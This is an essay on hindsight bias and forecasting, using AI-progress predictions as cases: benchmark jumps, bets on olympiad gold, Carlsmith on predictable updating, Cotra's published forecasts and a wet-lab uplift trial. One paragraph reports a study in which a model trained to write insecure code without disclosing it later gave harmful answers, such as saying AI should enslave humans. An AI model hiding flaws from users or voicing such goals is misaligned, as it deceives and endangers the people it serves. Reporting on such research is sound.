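In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, and reported that it solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. Soon afterwards, a trader commented on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that language models apparently needed no special mathematical training for contests, only more time on hard problems.

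Two months later Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a math benchmark. The mathematician Terence Tao said he expected its problems to resist AI for at least several years. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score on the benchmark from 2% to about 25%.

For the benchmark as a whole, Tao's expectation proved wrong within six weeks. But he had been commenting on some of the hardest problems, and about a quarter of the set was much easier. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, which few outsiders knew at the time. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved about 10% of the problems in Epoch AI's tests. Tao gave no probability, so nobody can say how many bits of surprise he should have recorded, or how much of his error came from his wording rather than from AI progress.

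In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that people find easy, to test whether a system can handle something it has not seen before. In June 2024, when he helped launch a $1 million prize for solving it, he argued that language models mainly reuse patterns they have memorised. Their best score had risen only from 0% to about 5% in four years. In December o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing power.

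The same day, Chollet called this a surprising and important jump and told readers to revise their intuitions about AI. He denied that o3 was generally intelligent, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also made a new forecast on the day an old one failed, predicting that o3 would score below 30% on the next version of the test. It scored only a few per cent when that version appeared in 2025.

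Chollet also suggested that o3 worked by searching through possible solutions written in words. He had previously recommended a similar approach, so the result left part of his theory intact. An OpenAI researcher described o3 more simply, as a language model with more of the same kind of training as o1. Tetlock's political experts also adjusted their theories after being wrong, although Chollet could point to an earlier recommendation. In 2025 he said his estimate of the time until general AI had fallen from about ten years to about five, which suggests that he did not use the adjustment to avoid changing his views.

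### The odds on olympiad gold

By the summer of 2025, many people had given probabilities for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best known were Paul Christiano's 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 16%. Readers of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* replied with their own forecasts, including one of 30%, based on the intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. Just before the contest, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI made two more forecasts, which commenters quoted in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

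| Who and when | Event | Probability | What happened | Recorded surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2022 | Gold by 2025 | 8% | Yes | 3.6 bits |
| Christiano, 2022 | AI solves the hardest problem by 2025 | 4% | No | 0.06 bits |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | Gold by 2025 | 16% | Yes | 2.6 bits |
| Reader of Christiano's post, 2022 | Gold by 2025 | 30% | Yes | 1.7 bits |
| Prediction market, 12 July 2025 | Gold by 2025 | 45% | Yes | 1.2 bits |
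| Burnham, July 2025 | Gold for Google's AlphaProof | 70% | No | 1.7 bits |
| Burnham, July 2025 | Language model solves problem 3 or 6, or finds a creative solution | 5% | Yes | 4.3 bits |

Yudkowsky won the bet and was less wrong than Christiano, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely.

Christiano explained his reasoning in a note under the prediction market, written in 2025 before the contest. When he and Yudkowsky began talking in 2021, he said that a gold medal was significantly more than five years away, and his snap judgment was that 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. No AI had improved that week, so he attributed his first error to overrating the difficulty of tasks in his own field, and to Yudkowsky having picked the claim that Christiano disagreed with most.

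Christiano suspected that a wish to be consistent had kept his final number too low, but he attributed the miss mainly to public progress in mathematics, which had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Hindsight bias would have made him remember his first view as closer to the outcome, but he volunteered that it had been even lower than the forecast he published.

Christiano also said that if an AI won gold, he had expected it to be a specialised theorem prover in a year when 28 points or fewer out of 42 were enough. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems. The 2024 contest roughly matched this expectation, because AlphaProof, a specialised system from Google, solved four of the six problems. In 2025 the threshold was 35 points, and OpenAI's general language model reached it exactly by solving five problems. According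 to Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Google's system got the same score on the same five problems. So the gold medal came in a way that Christiano had thought less likely than 8%, the probability he gave to a win of any kind.

But neither system solved problem 6, the hardest, which was the kind of problem he had been most confident about. In 2022 he had also written that if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but by less. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 should therefore have risen from 25% to somewhere below 40%. He conceded the bet, but that does not show whether he made the update.

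### Surprised, not surprised and "obviously going to happen"

Reactions to OpenAI's gold medal performance on the 2025 International Math Olympiad differed widely. Marginal Revolution's *Noam Brown reports* (2025) quotes Brown, an OpenAI researcher, calling it a milestone that many people had thought was years away. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that OpenAI staff said it surprised many of their colleagues. Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* says that people had not expected it and that prediction markets had thought gold unlikely. The market gave gold a 45% chance just before the result, so "unlikely" is only just accurate.

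Alexander Wei, who announced the result for OpenAI, had a forecast on record from 2021, when his doctoral supervisor, Steinhardt, had him predict the best score on the MATH benchmark in July 2025. Wei said 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic, but Google's Minerva passed that score in 2022. People announcing a breakthrough have a reason to mention how little they once expected, because it makes the achievement look larger. That doesn't make Wei's story false, and he gave Steinhardt the number at the time.

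In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter wrote that the gold medal "was obviously going to happen" and was no update for anyone paying attention. Others objected that the market had stood at about 40% shortly before. The commenter then said that he had bet on a gold medal in the same market, at a price he put at roughly 20%, and made a profit. He had thought the medal more likely than the market price implied, so his comment is not the clear case of hindsight bias it appears to be.

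However, a bet at 20% shows only that he thought the probability was higher than 20%, which is a much weaker claim than "obviously". He conceded that the market had once been around 85% and had fallen as the year went on, which means many people doubted that it would happen in those months. He also argued that the date mattered little to his view of AI, because with current methods a gold medal depended mainly on priorities and skilled developers. That argument is about how much to update, and it may be right even if "obviously" exaggerates what he knew.

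Some of the disagreement was about what had happened. One reader said nobody had forecast this result, then clarified that he meant gold from a general language model without a formal proof system. Many earlier forecasts, including the market's, counted gold by any AI. People who expected AlphaProof to win could therefore have expected an AI gold medal and still been very surprised that a general language model won it. If they remember only that an AI won gold, they will forget the more informative surprise.

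Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold at the IMO and gave only a 5% chance to a language model doing something like what OpenAI's did. Before the contest, in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, he had also distinguished results that would generate hype from results that would provide new information. In August, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that the five problems the systems solved were all much easier than the hardest one AlphaProof had solved in 2024. The sixth was much harder, so the contest had not tested the range in between.

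This version of "nothing new" deserves more trust than most, because the standard for a new result was public before the result. The 5% forecast was still a miss. Commenters noted that problem 3 has only about an 8% chance of being so easy, and that an existing Google model could already solve it some of the time. If a model had an even chance of solving a problem 3 that easy, that alone would contribute 4 percentage points to the forecast, leaving 1 point for harder versions of the problem, problem 6 and creative solutions. The 5% was probably a little low, but the unusually easy problem accounts for most of the surprise.

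### Carlsmith on updates that people can see coming

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, had nearly the opposite problem to hindsight bias. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he describes expecting language models to improve quickly. He knew about scaling laws, the regularities in how models improve with more computing power and data, and had no particular reason to think the trend would stop. But when he first used one of the new models, he felt a jolt and became more worried. By his own account, he should not have been very surprised given his explicit beliefs, but at a gut level he was.

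Carlsmith noticed many people becoming much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4. That makes sense if its abilities surprised them. But if they already expected AI to improve at about that rate, he argues, they had information they were not using. They could have worked out beforehand how worried they would be, and been that worried already.

On his view, a good forecaster can still know which way she will probably update. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is, and at 10% if it is not. Her probability of catastrophe today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. She expects that it will probably rise by 8 points when GPT-6 appears. She should not raise her estimate in advance, because there is also a 20% chance that it will fall by 32 points, which makes the expected change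 zero.

She makes the mistake while GPT-6 is still far away, by not taking the possibility seriously. She might say that a scary smart GPT-6 would raise her probability only to 20%, which makes her overall figure 18%. Then GPT-6 arrives, as capable as she expected, and her probability rises to 50%. She has learned little about AI from the new model, but she has learned that her earlier 20% was wrong, which she could have found out by imagining the situation more carefully.

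The same reasoning limits how far anyone should expect their beliefs to move. If a person's probability is 5% and she thinks there is a 60% chance it will later reach 10%, those cases alone contribute 0.6 × 10%, or 6%, to the average of her future probabilities, which is more than the 5% she holds now. So nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold.

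Christiano's promised updates pass this test. An 8% chance of rising from 25% to 40% is offset if four contests without a gold medal would have lowered his probability to about 23.7%. He said in 2022 how each result would change his mind, which is part of what Carlsmith recommends.

In a 2021 report, Carlsmith put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He also gave a 65% chance to the kind of advanced AI that could cause one, so the 5% implied that humanity would have about a 92% chance of surviving such systems if they were built. He soon realised that he would be much more frightened than that if he were facing such a machine, and he more than doubled his estimate. Because he had written the 5% down, he could not misremember it. But a consistent forecaster may give up to a 50% chance that an estimate will later double, so a single doubling may be a surprise of only 1 bit and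 does not prove that the 5% was badly reasoned.

### Objections to updating in advance

Some worries should grow predictably. Carlsmith gives an example from Katja Grace, an AI researcher. People in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile ahead saying so. They expect to see no sign, and their risk will then rise to 10%, even though they will probably survive. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe should likewise expect to become more worried for a while. But the rise should be small, and it would not justify jumping from 8% to 50%.

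A reader of the essay pointed out that when the quantity being forecast drifts slowly, a sensible forecaster may revise in the same direction many times in a row, and the revisions look predictable only to someone who has seen the whole series. Economists have studied this problem in forecasts of interest rates, and AI timelines may be like this too. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Before correcting for that pattern, experts must decide whether it reflects a lasting bias or a run of surprises that could end next year, which is much easier to judge afterwards.

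Hindsight bias can make an update look more foreseeable than it was. Carlsmith describes an "oh, duh" feeling on seeing things that he would have predicted if anyone had asked. He has good evidence for this in one case. Some months before a paper about intelligent agents living in simulated worlds affected him strongly, a friend had told him that such agents would soon exist, and he had agreed. Without a conversation like that, the feeling that he should have known could come from hindsight bias.

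Another reader questioned whether the scaling laws had pointed so clearly to fast progress. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Some people concluded that training runs would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so the trend would have to stop before then, and AI progress would stall unless general AI arrived first. The doubling time later turned out to be closer to 6 to 10 months, which left the trend more room to continue. On this account, a careful person in 2020 could have expected a slowdown from the same evidence, and people who now think the signs were clear are overlooking those that pointed the other way.

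Updating in advance also requires trusting the judgment of a future self. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is afraid of flying and knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise once she boards, but who should not raise it now. He trusts his future self more about AI, because that self will have seen more. But he admits that people quickly get used to things, so an AI that would once have alarmed them can seem ordinary when it arrives. A calm future self may have learned that the danger was exaggerated, or may have forgotten why the AI seemed dangerous.

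Carlsmith warns against using the rule to defend an old number. Suppose a sceptic has put the chance of catastrophe at one in five million, and new evidence makes her want to say 20%. Her earlier forecast implied that she would almost certainly never reach 20%, so she might conclude that she is overreacting and hold back. The more likely explanation is that her first number was far too low. Carlsmith advises admitting the mistake and moving to the best current estimate. Otherwise, a commitment to consistency could slow updating as much as a false memory, and Christiano suspected that it had affected his own 8%.

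## Practices that keep a surprise on record

Warning people about hindsight bias does not seem to protect them from it. The LessWrong post *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) in which people judged whether a city needed to take precautions against a flood. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought a flood likely enough to require precautions. Of those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent for taking none. A third group knew about the flood and read an instruction to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of them found the city negligent.

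Forecasters who want to keep a record of a surprise therefore have to change what they do, either when they look back or before they know the outcome.

### Considering other outcomes

Without any preparation, a person who has learned what happened can explain how things could have turned out differently. This acts on the first step of Fischhoff's argument, because an outcome that looks less inevitable should raise the recalled forecast less.

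In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues tested whether giving reasons for each possible outcome reduces the bias among 194 neuropsychologists. Each read a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each diagnosis without knowing the answer. Others learned that one of the three was correct and said what they would have estimated without that knowledge. Some participants also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be right. Roese and Vohs report that giving reasons reduced the bias but, despite the paper's title, did not eliminate it. They still call this the one debiasing strategy proven consistently effective, and cite studies of auditors, judges and policy analysts, as well as Slovic and Fischhoff's experiment in which people considered opposite results.

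The practice can also increase hindsight bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker gave students Fischhoff's passage about the British and the Gurkas, told some of them who had won, and asked for either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won. The table shows the average probability for the ending students had read about. In the first experiment, students estimated the other side's chances, so the table shows 100% minus their answers.

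| | Did not know the ending | Knew it, listed nothing | Knew it, listed 2 thoughts | Knew it, listed 10 thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (56 students) | 45% | not tested | 55% | 76% |
| Second experiment (79 students) | 48% | 58% | 54% | 68% |

In the second experiment, knowing the ending raised the estimate by 10 points, and trying to think of ten alternatives raised it by 10 more. Few students reached ten; the average was 6.7 in the first experiment and 8.8 in the second. They rated the task hard (a median of 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3 for those who listed two). As in the similar experiment by Sanna, Schwarz and Small, the students seem to have taken the difficulty as evidence against the alternatives.

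The evidence that listing two thoughts helps is weaker than the evidence that listing ten does harm. Listing two lowered the estimate by 4 points compared with listing none, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 20 students in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a 13-point fall, which would more than remove the bias, to a 5-point rise.

Sanna and Schwarz repeated the experiment in *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), using a college football game and the 2000 American presidential election. Participants found it difficult to list twelve alternatives, and doing so increased the bias. But when they blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, the bias tended to shrink. This suggests that people who struggle to imagine another outcome could guard against the bias by considering that they may just not know the subject well.

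Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three alternatives. Two are easy to find for the 2025 olympiad, where a harder third problem or a threshold one point higher might have kept OpenAI's model from winning the medal. Someone who writes both down that day will find it harder to believe later that the medal was inevitable that year.

Munnich and colleagues suggest that teachers and journalists could ask "how could the opposite have occurred?" whenever they present a research finding. Their experiments could not show whether this works. They also describe a finding by Hirt and others (2004) that people who imagined a different winner of a basketball division gave less biased judgments about American football and television comedies too. This happened among people who enjoy thinking hard, and when the alternative was easy to imagine.

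Considering alternative outcomes can make a person less sure that the actual outcome was inevitable, but no improvement to the method would let her recover her original forecast of, say, 10%.

### Writing down the number and the reasons

A written forecast can keep a surprise on record. The hypothetical forecaster with the slow and fast views of a technology might have written the following entry before the milestone arrived.

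| Part of the entry | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the technology reach the milestone within two years, as judged by the published results of a named laboratory? |
| Forecast | 10% |
| Reasons | 80% on the slow view, which gives the milestone a 5% chance, and 20% on the fast view, which gives it 30% |
| Best reason to expect the opposite | Two new teams started work on it this year |
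| Surprising result | The milestone arrives (3.3 bits). If it does not, the surprise is 0.15 bits |
| Change of view if it arrives | Fast view from 20% to 60%. Next similar milestone: 20% |
| Change of view if it doesn't | Fast view from 20% to about 16%. Next similar milestone: 9% |
| What would not count | A result that depends on the test questions having leaked |

A forecaster can check that the revisions she has committed to are consistent, since their probability-weighted average should equal her current forecast. If she sees a 10% chance of revising to 60% and a 90% chance of revising to about 16%, the average is her current 20%.

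The last row deals with excuses like the ones Tetlock's political experts made, which recording a number alone would not prevent. A forecaster who has listed the acceptable excuses in advance will at least notice when she wants to add another.

A forecaster who records a number without her reasons has to rely on memory for much of what she thought. If the entry contained only "10%", she might decide two years later that both views had given the milestone about 10%. Her recorded surprise of 3.3 bits would be accurate, but she would have no reason to prefer the fast view, since both views would seem to have failed equally.

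Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress and now works at METR, nearly misremembered why one of her forecasts had missed. In December 2024 she forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue (December's revenue multiplied by twelve) of about $17 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was about $30.5 billion. Looking back in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she first thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue during the year, which had turned out very close to $17 billion. Then she realised that she must have multiplied the starting figure in the questionnaire by a growth rate, so her forecast was of the right quantity but too low. A one-line note of her reasoning ("three to four times last year's figure") would have shown which quantity she had forecast.

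Writing down a reason why a forecast might be wrong may help before the outcome is known. In experiments with general-knowledge questions, people who had to write a reason why their chosen answer might be wrong matched their confidence to their accuracy better, while writing a reason in favour of the answer did not have this effect. The opposing reason is therefore one of the few parts of the entry that directly affect calibration, the last of the four steps. Writing reasons may also help people remember their forecasts. Roese and Vohs cite Hell and others (1988) as evidence that people who thought an answer through at the time later recall it more accurately and show less hindsight bias.

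The forecaster should read her entry before she reads explanations of the outcome. She cannot avoid the news itself, but explanations add to hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that the bias also grows with the time between an event and the judgment about it. They make the sensible guess that the best time for that judgment may be a few hours after the event, when emotions have settled and memory has not yet changed much.

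Recording dates also matters, at least for forecasts that people revise. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009) in which people repeatedly estimated the chances of an outcome as events unfolded, then tried to recreate their estimates after seeing the end. They remembered well how their estimates had changed, including how quickly they had become confident, but they placed all the changes too early. The events lasted less than a minute, so applying this finding to opinions that change over years is a stretch. If it does apply, a person who became convinced in 2024 that AI would win an olympiad gold medal might correctly remember how she became convinced but sincerely date it to 2022.

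Accounts written after an event are no substitute for an entry. Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2022) note that hindsight bias occurs in written work such as Wikipedia articles as well as in individual memory. A forecaster who tries to recover her old view by reading a history of the period may therefore pick up other people's bias.

A written forecast accurately preserves the original probability, but it is less certain to help people learn more. The best indirect evidence comes from Brod and colleagues' experiments, in which predicting first helped students learn. But the students learned facts within minutes, and the experiments didn't test whether rereading a prediction a year later helps. A forecaster can also reread her "10%" and feel foolish for having written it. Recording her reasons partly guards against this by reminding her what she did and didn't know.

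### Collecting forecasts before results appear

Before publishing an experiment, researchers can describe the design to other people and ask them to predict the result. Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt made the case for this in *Predict Science to Improve Science* (2019). Once colleagues have seen a result, many will feel that they knew it already, and without earlier forecasts nobody can say how much the study changed their minds. Forecasts also make it easier to publish experiments that find no effect, because a null result is interesting if experts expected a large effect. And they can help researchers choose which of many possible treatments to test.

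This practice counters the second step, the loss of surprise, more in readers than in authors. Jan Betley and colleagues used a version of it for *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had trained a language model to write code with security holes without telling the user, and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Before releasing the paper, they showed AI researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how expected or surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising.

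Hiding the real results in a longer list was a good precaution, because a respondent asked about one strange result can guess that something strange probably happened. But ratings of surprise are less useful than probabilities, since a researcher who calls a result "very surprising" might have given it a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance. The survey records only foresight, so it could reveal hindsight bias only if the same people also said, after publication, how surprised they had been.

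A larger exercise concerned the risk that language models might help amateurs make biological weapons. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 that gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus commonly used in laboratories. Some participants could use the internet, and others could also use several language models, some without their usual safeguards.

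Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
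| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages in the last row correspond to five people out of 76 and four out of 77. The forecasters had expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt had this kind of null result in mind. Without the forecasts, many readers might have said it was obvious that a chatbot can't teach anyone to handle cells.

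The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, even though the virologists knew the laboratory work best. That order may be partly luck, because the groups were small. The trial was also too small to show that the models were useless. Its results are consistent with an improvement of about six percentage points, which would nearly have doubled the internet-only group's success rate.

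### Stating updates in advance

Recording in advance what one will conclude from each possible result targets the third step, from surprise to updating. It also makes failures to update visible, as Tetlock showed when he compared his experts' later confidence with the confidence their earlier answers implied they should have.

Parry and colleagues asked all 77 of Active Site's forecasters for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results of the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

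Thirty unchanged answers after such a large miss don't necessarily show a failure to learn. A forecaster who had expected novices to fail had nothing to correct, and eight of the 15 most accurate forecasters left their estimates alone. Others may have thought that an outbreak depends more on who wants to cause one than on what novices can do in eight weeks.

The forecasters' conditional answers allow a better test. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of novices succeeded with the internet alone and 25% with language models, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it was 1.3%. So the forecasters thought a success rate near 25% instead of 5% should more than double the risk. But when they learned that the real figure was 5%, not the 27% they had expected, they lowered their risk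 estimate by only a third.

There are innocent explanations for the difference. A strong result from a 2026 trial would involve newer models, closer to the year of the forecast, and so might matter more than a weak result from 2025. People's first estimates should also have allowed for the chance of a weak result. For example, a forecaster might think weak and strong results equally likely, and put the risk at 0.2% after a weak result and 0.4% after a strong one. She should begin at 0.3% and fall to 0.2% if the result is weak. The medians can't show whether individual forecasters reasoned like this. An experimenter would have to compare each person's new estimate with the one they had said they would give after that result.

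In the second survey, respondents saw each other's forecasts as well as the results, and their estimates of the risk moved closer together. Some may have been responding to their colleagues' forecasts rather than the novices' results. Showing a randomly chosen half of the respondents only the results would have separated the two influences.

After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters recorded predictions for a possible repeat of the trial. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with language models would succeed in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Most forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range for people who had just been wrong by a factor of five. In a trial of the same size, one extra success would move the result by more than a percentage point.

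### Scoring oneself in public

Cotra does most of this on her blog. When she scored her 2025 forecasts, she found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. She thought she had made the opposite errors in earlier years, but said it was hard to tell because she had registered no clear predictions then. Her 2025 record could not confirm or correct that memory, but it gave her a firm basis for comparison with the next year.

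In mid-January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of December. Her median for METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes half the time, was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. She also listed five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. She gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research, which she defined as the leading company being able to fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed.

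*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revises a time-horizon forecast that looked clearly too low by early March. METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after its predecessor. The new guess was more than 100 hours by December.

Because she had published her reasoning along with the number, she could find the step that had failed. She had relied on a rule of thumb, based on the trend since 2019, that time horizons double about twice a year. She knew that progress might have sped up, so she had raised her median from about 20 hours to 24. But the trend since 2024 implied about 43 hours by the end of 2026, and the trend during 2025 alone implied about 54. She concluded that she would have done better to use only the previous year's pace. She can apply this lesson about method to other forecasts, and it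 is more useful than a general resolution to expect faster progress.

In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored the ten tasks, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

| Field | Task she put at 80% | By mid-August | Task she put at 20% | By mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top human player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
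| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a 10-minute film that could pass at a festival | Not done, but possible by December |
| Game design | Make a simple story game with two hours of play | Probably done | Make a story game as good as one of her favourites | Not done |
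| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

She judged that progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, games a little ahead, and video and logistics about on schedule. Overall, she thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

That figure is an impression, because a list of yes-or-no tasks doesn't measure speed. A formal score at the end of the year would be exact, but it wouldn't show whether her errors leaned in one direction. If four of the five likely tasks and one of the five unlikely ones happen, as she expected, her Brier score will be 0.16. The score will be the same if all five likely tasks and two unlikely ones happen, but then both of her misses will be in the same direction, which is a sign of underestimating AI.

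Cotra did not think that smaller milestones coming early meant she should mechanically raise her probabilities for extreme ones, such as the automation of AI research. One reason was that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. The other was that people whose views she respected had told her at the time that her forecasts were probably somewhat too high.

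The first reason is a good one, and an example shows how much it could matter. Suppose someone gives the fast view a 20% chance, and thinks automation this year has a 30% chance on the fast view and a 5% chance on the slow one, which makes 10% overall. If the early milestones are twice as likely on the fast view, her probability for the fast view rises to 33% and for automation to 13%. If AI would reach the milestones early on either view, and they are only 1.2 times as likely on the fast one, her probability for automation rises only to 11%. Both figures are far below what she would get by raising 10% by the same 30% to 50% a few times over.

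The second reason is weaker. Other people's opinions were evidence in January, but the results since then suggest that those people were too cautious about the nearer milestones. Their doubts are still a reason for restraint if they concerned the extreme milestones in particular. In March, Cotra wrote that some of them had found her 10% for automated research a bit high, and that the figure now seemed about right again. So the surprise may have stopped her from lowering the figure, which is not visible in the figure itself.

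The August score was deliberately early. The forecasts resolve on 31 December 2026, and several tasks could change column before then. An interim score is most useful for finding mistakes of method, as it was in March. It is a less fair test of calibration, because events that happen early are bound to be ones the forecaster underestimated, while those she overestimated can't be counted as misses until the last day.

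### Practising with quick answers

One forecast a year is too few to check calibration, but a quiz can produce dozens of results in an afternoon. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini built a quiz called the GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge. It shows players a task, asks for the probability that GPT-4 can do it, and then reveals whether it did. It scores players by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual result, which is the recorded surprise in different units. Carlini wrote that many people make confident claims about what language models can't do, and he wanted them to test themselves.

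In 2024 he published another set of questions about what AI would be like in 2025 and 2027. When the first of them resolved, he told his readers that they had probably been overconfident.

These quizzes act on the last step, because they show people the gap between their confidence and their accuracy before they can forget either. Research on expertise gives some reason to expect this to help. Roese and Vohs write that weather forecasters, chess players and insurers get frequent, clear feedback that lets them adjust their confidence, while judges and stockbrokers rarely get it. They also describe a baseball simulator in which players predicted where each ball they hit would land, saw where it went, and then recalled their prediction. Over dozens of attempts, expert players misremembered their predictions less than novices did.

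But experts differ from novices in many ways besides feedback, so the comparison does not show that a novice who takes a quiz will improve. A quiz about what GPT-4 can do also teaches people about GPT-4, so someone who learns that it fails at a certain kind of puzzle may score better on the next puzzle without being better calibrated about the next model. The randomised training in the Good Judgment Project is stronger evidence that practice with probabilities can reduce overconfidence.

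### Costs

Keeping records takes time and is easy to do badly. A forecaster who writes a vague question can overlook a miss as easily as if she had forgotten the forecast. Cotra's questions were clearer than most, but several were still hard to resolve. AI seemed to have all the abilities needed to organise a birthday party, for example, but she knew of no documented case. When she first announced that her forecast about a mathematics paper had proved wrong, readers objected that AI could find publishable proofs but perhaps could not explain them well enough to write the paper. She explained that she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she made the forecast, which is honest but relies on a memory that nobody can check.

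The definitions and measurements used to judge a forecast can also change. The January forecast about Slay the Spire 2 was that AI would not match a top player after "some time to learn the game", while the August post specifies a top player who has been playing for 50 hours. By August, Cotra also preferred a different definition of automated AI research from the one she had forecast. She said so, and thought the two milestones would arrive at about the same time. METR's new set of tasks raised its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from about 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and correcting an error lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. By then METR had so few long tasks left that the range of uncertainty for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, and a forecast of 24 hours could be impossible to resolve.

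The remedy for a vague forecasting question is to name the source, the version and the judge in it. But this makes the forecasting record less representative, because the things people can define exactly are not a fair sample of the things they have opinions about. If AI does best on well-defined tasks, a record made up of them will show forecasters underestimating AI, and they may wrongly apply that lesson to tasks that are harder to define.

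People also record forecasts selectively without meaning to. In the earlier example, a forecaster gave twenty events a 10% chance each and six of them happened. If she had made four of those six forecasts in conversation and never written them down, her notebook would show two events out of sixteen, or 12.5%, and she would look well calibrated. Forecasters can avoid this by deciding in advance which questions to record, such as every question on a list that somebody else drew up, as Cotra did for 2025. Publishing a fixed list also prevents a forecaster from keeping two sets of forecasts and showing only the better one.

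Public records put forecasters under pressure to be consistent, which Christiano suspected had affected his own 8%. They can also tempt people to choose safe questions or give forecasts that will not embarrass them. But Cotra would not have learned that others thought her 10% was too high if she had not published it.

Finally, a vivid record of one miss can lead forecasters to draw too broad a lesson. Anyone who concluded from the benchmark contests that forecasters always underestimate AI, and so raised every forecast, would have done even worse on the wet-lab trial, where the median forecast was already five times too high. Cotra's errors on benchmarks changed direction within a year, from too high in 2025 to too low in her later forecast of 24 hours. If she had lowered that forecast to correct for 2025, it would have been even further off.

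A forecaster can limit her reaction to a surprise by deciding how many past forecasts her current confidence should count as. Suppose she thinks that about 10% of the events she puts at 10% happen, and she holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen 20 such forecasts, two of which came true. If the next such event happens, the count becomes three out of 21 and her estimate rises to 14%. If six of the next twenty happen instead, the count becomes eight out of 40 and her estimate rises to 20%. A single surprise should prompt her to look for a mistake in her reasoning, as Cotra did in March, but it is too little evidence to change all her other forecasts.
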